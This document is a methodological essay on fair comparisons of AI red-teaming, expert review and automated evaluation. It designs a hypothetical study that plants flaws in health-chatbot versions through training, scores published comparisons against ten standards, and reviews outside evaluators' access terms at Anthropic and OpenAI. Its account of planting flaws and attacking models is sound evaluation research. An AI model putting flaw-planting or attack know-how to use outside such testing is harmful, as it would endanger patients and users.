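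The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that evaluators comparing models should always score outputs in the same way, but may vary the prompts to find out the best each model can do. Comparisons of methods could follow the same principle, with each method working in its own way and one panel judging all the findings. The network also tells evaluators who refine a test repeatedly to document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. Readers could then see whether a team had tried 20 versions of its attacker software and published the best.

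STREAM, a 2025 standard for how AI companies report their chemical and biological evaluations, covers the quality of individual evaluations but not comparisons between methods. An official standard for such comparisons seems unlikely soon. NIST has outlined a general standard for AI testing, but it doesn't expect the draft to prescribe particular methods because the field is changing fast.

### A protocol for three arms

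The following hypothetical study applies all ten standards to the health chatbot. Its claim is about the chance that one $400 examination will report the flaw planted in a chatbot.

A design group with no stake in any method prepares 32 versions of the chatbot from two open-weight models. Twenty-four have one planted flaw each, and the other eight have had similar training on harmless material, so that signs of retraining don't reveal which versions are flawed. The supporters of each method propose 20 flaws, as do a hospital's safety staff, and the design group draws 24 of the 80 at random. It plants half of them by training on documents and half by training on conversations, because the way a flaw is planted can change which method finds it.

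| | Human red-teaming | Expert review | Automated evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32 clinicians | The same 32 clinicians | 8 teams of engineers |
| Task | Question the chatbot and follow up weak answers | Read 80 of its answers to a sample of patients' questions | Run a test set and scoring software chosen before seeing any version |
| Examinations | 4 per clinician, 128 in all | 4 per clinician, 128 in all | 16 per team, 128 in all |
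| Limit per examination | 4 hours at $100 an hour | 4 hours at $100 an hour | $400 of labour, fees and computing |
| Report | Up to 3 findings | Up to 3 findings | Up to 3 findings |

The researchers randomly assign versions to clinicians and teams. Every version is examined four times with each method, and no clinician sees the same version twice. Half the clinicians start with red-teaming and half with review. As a baseline, research assistants with no medical training spend four hours on each version and report anything that looks dangerous. An advocate of each method approves that method's arm of the study. The researchers report the cost of developing the test sets separately.

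All findings are put in the same format. Two physicians from outside the arms judge each one without knowing its source, and a third settles disagreements. They decide whether it describes the planted flaw, a real failure that nobody planted, or neither. To measure the judges' errors, the design group mixes in 120 invented findings whose correct verdicts it knows, 40 in the style of each arm. These are too few to detect small differences, but they would reveal a judge who accepts 90% of the real failures from one arm and 50% from another.

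The arms would cost up to $153,600, the baseline about $4,000 and the judging about $23,000. The total would be roughly $180,000, excluding the cost of preparing the chatbots and paying the organisers. The study would take perhaps three months. Adding attacker software as a fourth arm would cost another $51,200, plus judging.

Clinicians in each arm examine flawed versions 96 times. If the true detection rates are 60% with one method and 40% with the other, the standard error of the difference is √(0.24/96 + 0.24/96), or about 7 percentage points, assuming the examinations are independent. The preregistered analysis first tests for any difference among the three arms, and compares pairs only if it finds one. With this procedure, the study would detect the 20-point gap about three times in four.

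The estimate for the automated arm is less certain because each team supplies 12 of its 96 results on average. With a correlation of only 0.1 between results from the same team, the 96 results give about as much information as 46 independent ones. Recruiting more teams would help more than preparing more chatbots.

The plan states in advance what would count against each method:

- Human red-teaming does badly if the same clinicians find significantly more planted flaws by reading answers.
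- Expert review does badly if they find significantly more by questioning the chatbot.
- Automated evaluation does badly if both other methods find significantly more than it does.
- Any method does badly if it fails to beat the research assistants.

If a method finds more flaws but has significantly lower precision, the team reports a trade-off and doesn't declare a winner. The study also can't show which method best estimates how often patients will get bad advice. Estimating that rate is probably the greatest strength of automated evaluation, so its supporters might fairly ask for a second study that compares how well the methods do it.

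### Three published comparisons against the standards

None of the best-known comparisons meets all ten standards. In the table, "not disclosed" means that the main published account does not give the information.

| Standard | Crucible | GPT-Red | ARES |
|---|---|---|---|
| One claim and estimand | Partly: clear success rate, but a causal claim | Partly: unclear what the human 13% counts | Partly: several risk scores |
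| Declared allegiances | Employer named, expectations not disclosed | Employer named, expectations not disclosed | Developer and partner named, expectations not disclosed |
| Advocates' approval | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Neutral choice of cases and targets | No: the company's own platform | Cases largely yes, target no | Not disclosed |
| Random assignment or crossover | No: users chose | No: human attacks came from an earlier contest | Yes: crossover |
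| Budgets in several units | Attempts given, money not disclosed | Partly: GPT-Red's time not disclosed | Conversations given, money not disclosed |
| Instructions | Challenges public | Partly disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Blinded judging and error rates | Little judgement needed | Error rates per arm not disclosed | No: experts knew which tool they used |
| Simple baseline | No | Yes: a general-purpose model | Yes: an ordinary chat interface |
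| Preregistration | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Adding up the cells to rank the studies would be a mistake, because one serious fault can outweigh several strengths. Crucible, for example, needed little human judgement, but it let users choose whether to automate, and that alone leaves its claimed advantage unproved.

Preregistration was missing, and adding it would have been among the easiest improvements. It would have been harder for Crucible, whose logs existed before the analysis began, but Mulla and colleagues could have registered their definition of automation before calculating any success rates.

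### Outside evaluators' access and their right to publish

A neutral team needs a company's permission to test its unreleased model, and the terms of that permission can bring back the bias that neutrality was meant to remove. Two arrangements from autumn 2026 show what companies have accepted, though neither was for a comparison of evaluation methods.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had employee-like access to the company. One criterion for evaluators is that they hold no equity in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, and that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic can't veto publication, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent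 chez Anthropic* (2026). METR is funded by donations, although AI companies have also given it access to models and free use of them.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

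METR could also disagree with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Outsiders can't check the redacted evidence. When the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic refused to supply the full report because it contained commercially sensitive information that could help other developers. In its reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

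In November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors for a pilot of embedded assessments. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the pilot fell short of the promise.

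Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff have six weeks of access to a handful of models and selected internal evaluations. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce takes no payment and keeps editorial control, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

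Some of the terms protect readers. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions, and will describe its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. It will also give the unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits of its work publicly.

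A company's access terms could unintentionally favour one arm of a comparison study. Its security screening might exclude some of the best red-teamers. It might approve the expert reviewers' request for internal records but decline the red-teamers' request for more computing power. If the target stayed internal, nobody outside the company would ever see the result.

A comparison of methods needs to reveal very little, and the number of planted flaws that each arm found is of little use to a competitor. Before the study starts, the researchers and the company could agree on which results the company can't redact, such as each arm's findings, budget and judging errors. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. Publishing these results would be an easy first step. Researchers can also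 avoid asking permission by using open-weight models, though these are usually some months behind the best closed ones.

### Two objections

A careful study can still be useful if a company replaces its chatbot before the study ends, which could easily happen in three months. Much of the work is preparing the list of flaws, the instructions and the judging guide, and the next study can reuse most of it if the flaws remain secret. An unfair study done in a week will also go out of date, and its results may be wrong from the start.

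Comparison results go out of date. GPT-Red, for example, did far worse against a later model trained against it. A study should therefore name the versions of its targets and tools, and researchers should repeat it on a few new targets when either changes substantially. A repeat this small will detect only a large change in the methods' ranking. A company that has to decide next week can't wait even for a small repeat, so it will have to use the best existing study and its own judgement.

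Another worry is that strict standards will prevent useful small studies. A journal that required full compliance would have rejected the ARES trial, which was small but produced practical information. Requiring full compliance would also leave most comparisons to companies that can spend $180,000 and have a stake in the result.

These standards should apply only to claims that one method is better than another. A team that describes a pilot, a new kind of failure or its experience with a tool doesn't need a counterbalanced crossover. Small teams can make comparative claims together, but only if they all publish their results. If ten teams follow the same plan with seven experts each, their pooled result covers 70 experts and shows how much the result varies with who ran the study.

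### What a small team should do first

France's national institute for AI evaluation advises evaluators with limited resources to begin by establishing which decision their work should inform, according to the AI Security Institute. For a team of two or three people with a few thousand dollars, a sensible order would be:

| Priority | Standard | Cheapest useful version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One claim and estimand | One sentence, with the decision it will inform |
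| 2 | Preregistration and publication | A two-page plan in a public registry and a fixed date for posting the results |
| 3 | Simple baseline | The unmodified requests, with as many attempts as the best-funded arm |
| 4 | Blinded judging | Two outsiders label 50 responses from each arm, including some that the judge passed |
| 5 | Random assignment or crossover | The same few people use every method, half of them in each order |
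| 6 | Neutral choice of cases and targets | A random draw from a public collection that neither side wrote |
| 7 | Advocates' approval | One call with an experienced user of the rival method |
| 8 | Budgets in several units | A log of hours, fees, attempts and access |
| 9 | Disclosed instructions | The full text in an appendix |
| 10 | Declared allegiances | Two sentences from each author |

The order reflects a judgement about how much bias each step is likely to prevent for the effort it takes. Without a clear estimand, nobody can interpret the result, even if the team takes every other precaution. Declaring allegiances comes last because it doesn't change how anyone runs the study. But the last three steps together take an afternoon, so no team needs to skip them.

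The order also depends on the study. If a program can check every finding, blinded judging matters much less, and the team should spend the money on more participants. If the team built one of the methods itself, the call with an experienced user of the rival method should move up to second, because that person is most likely to notice an unfair setup while there's still time to change it.
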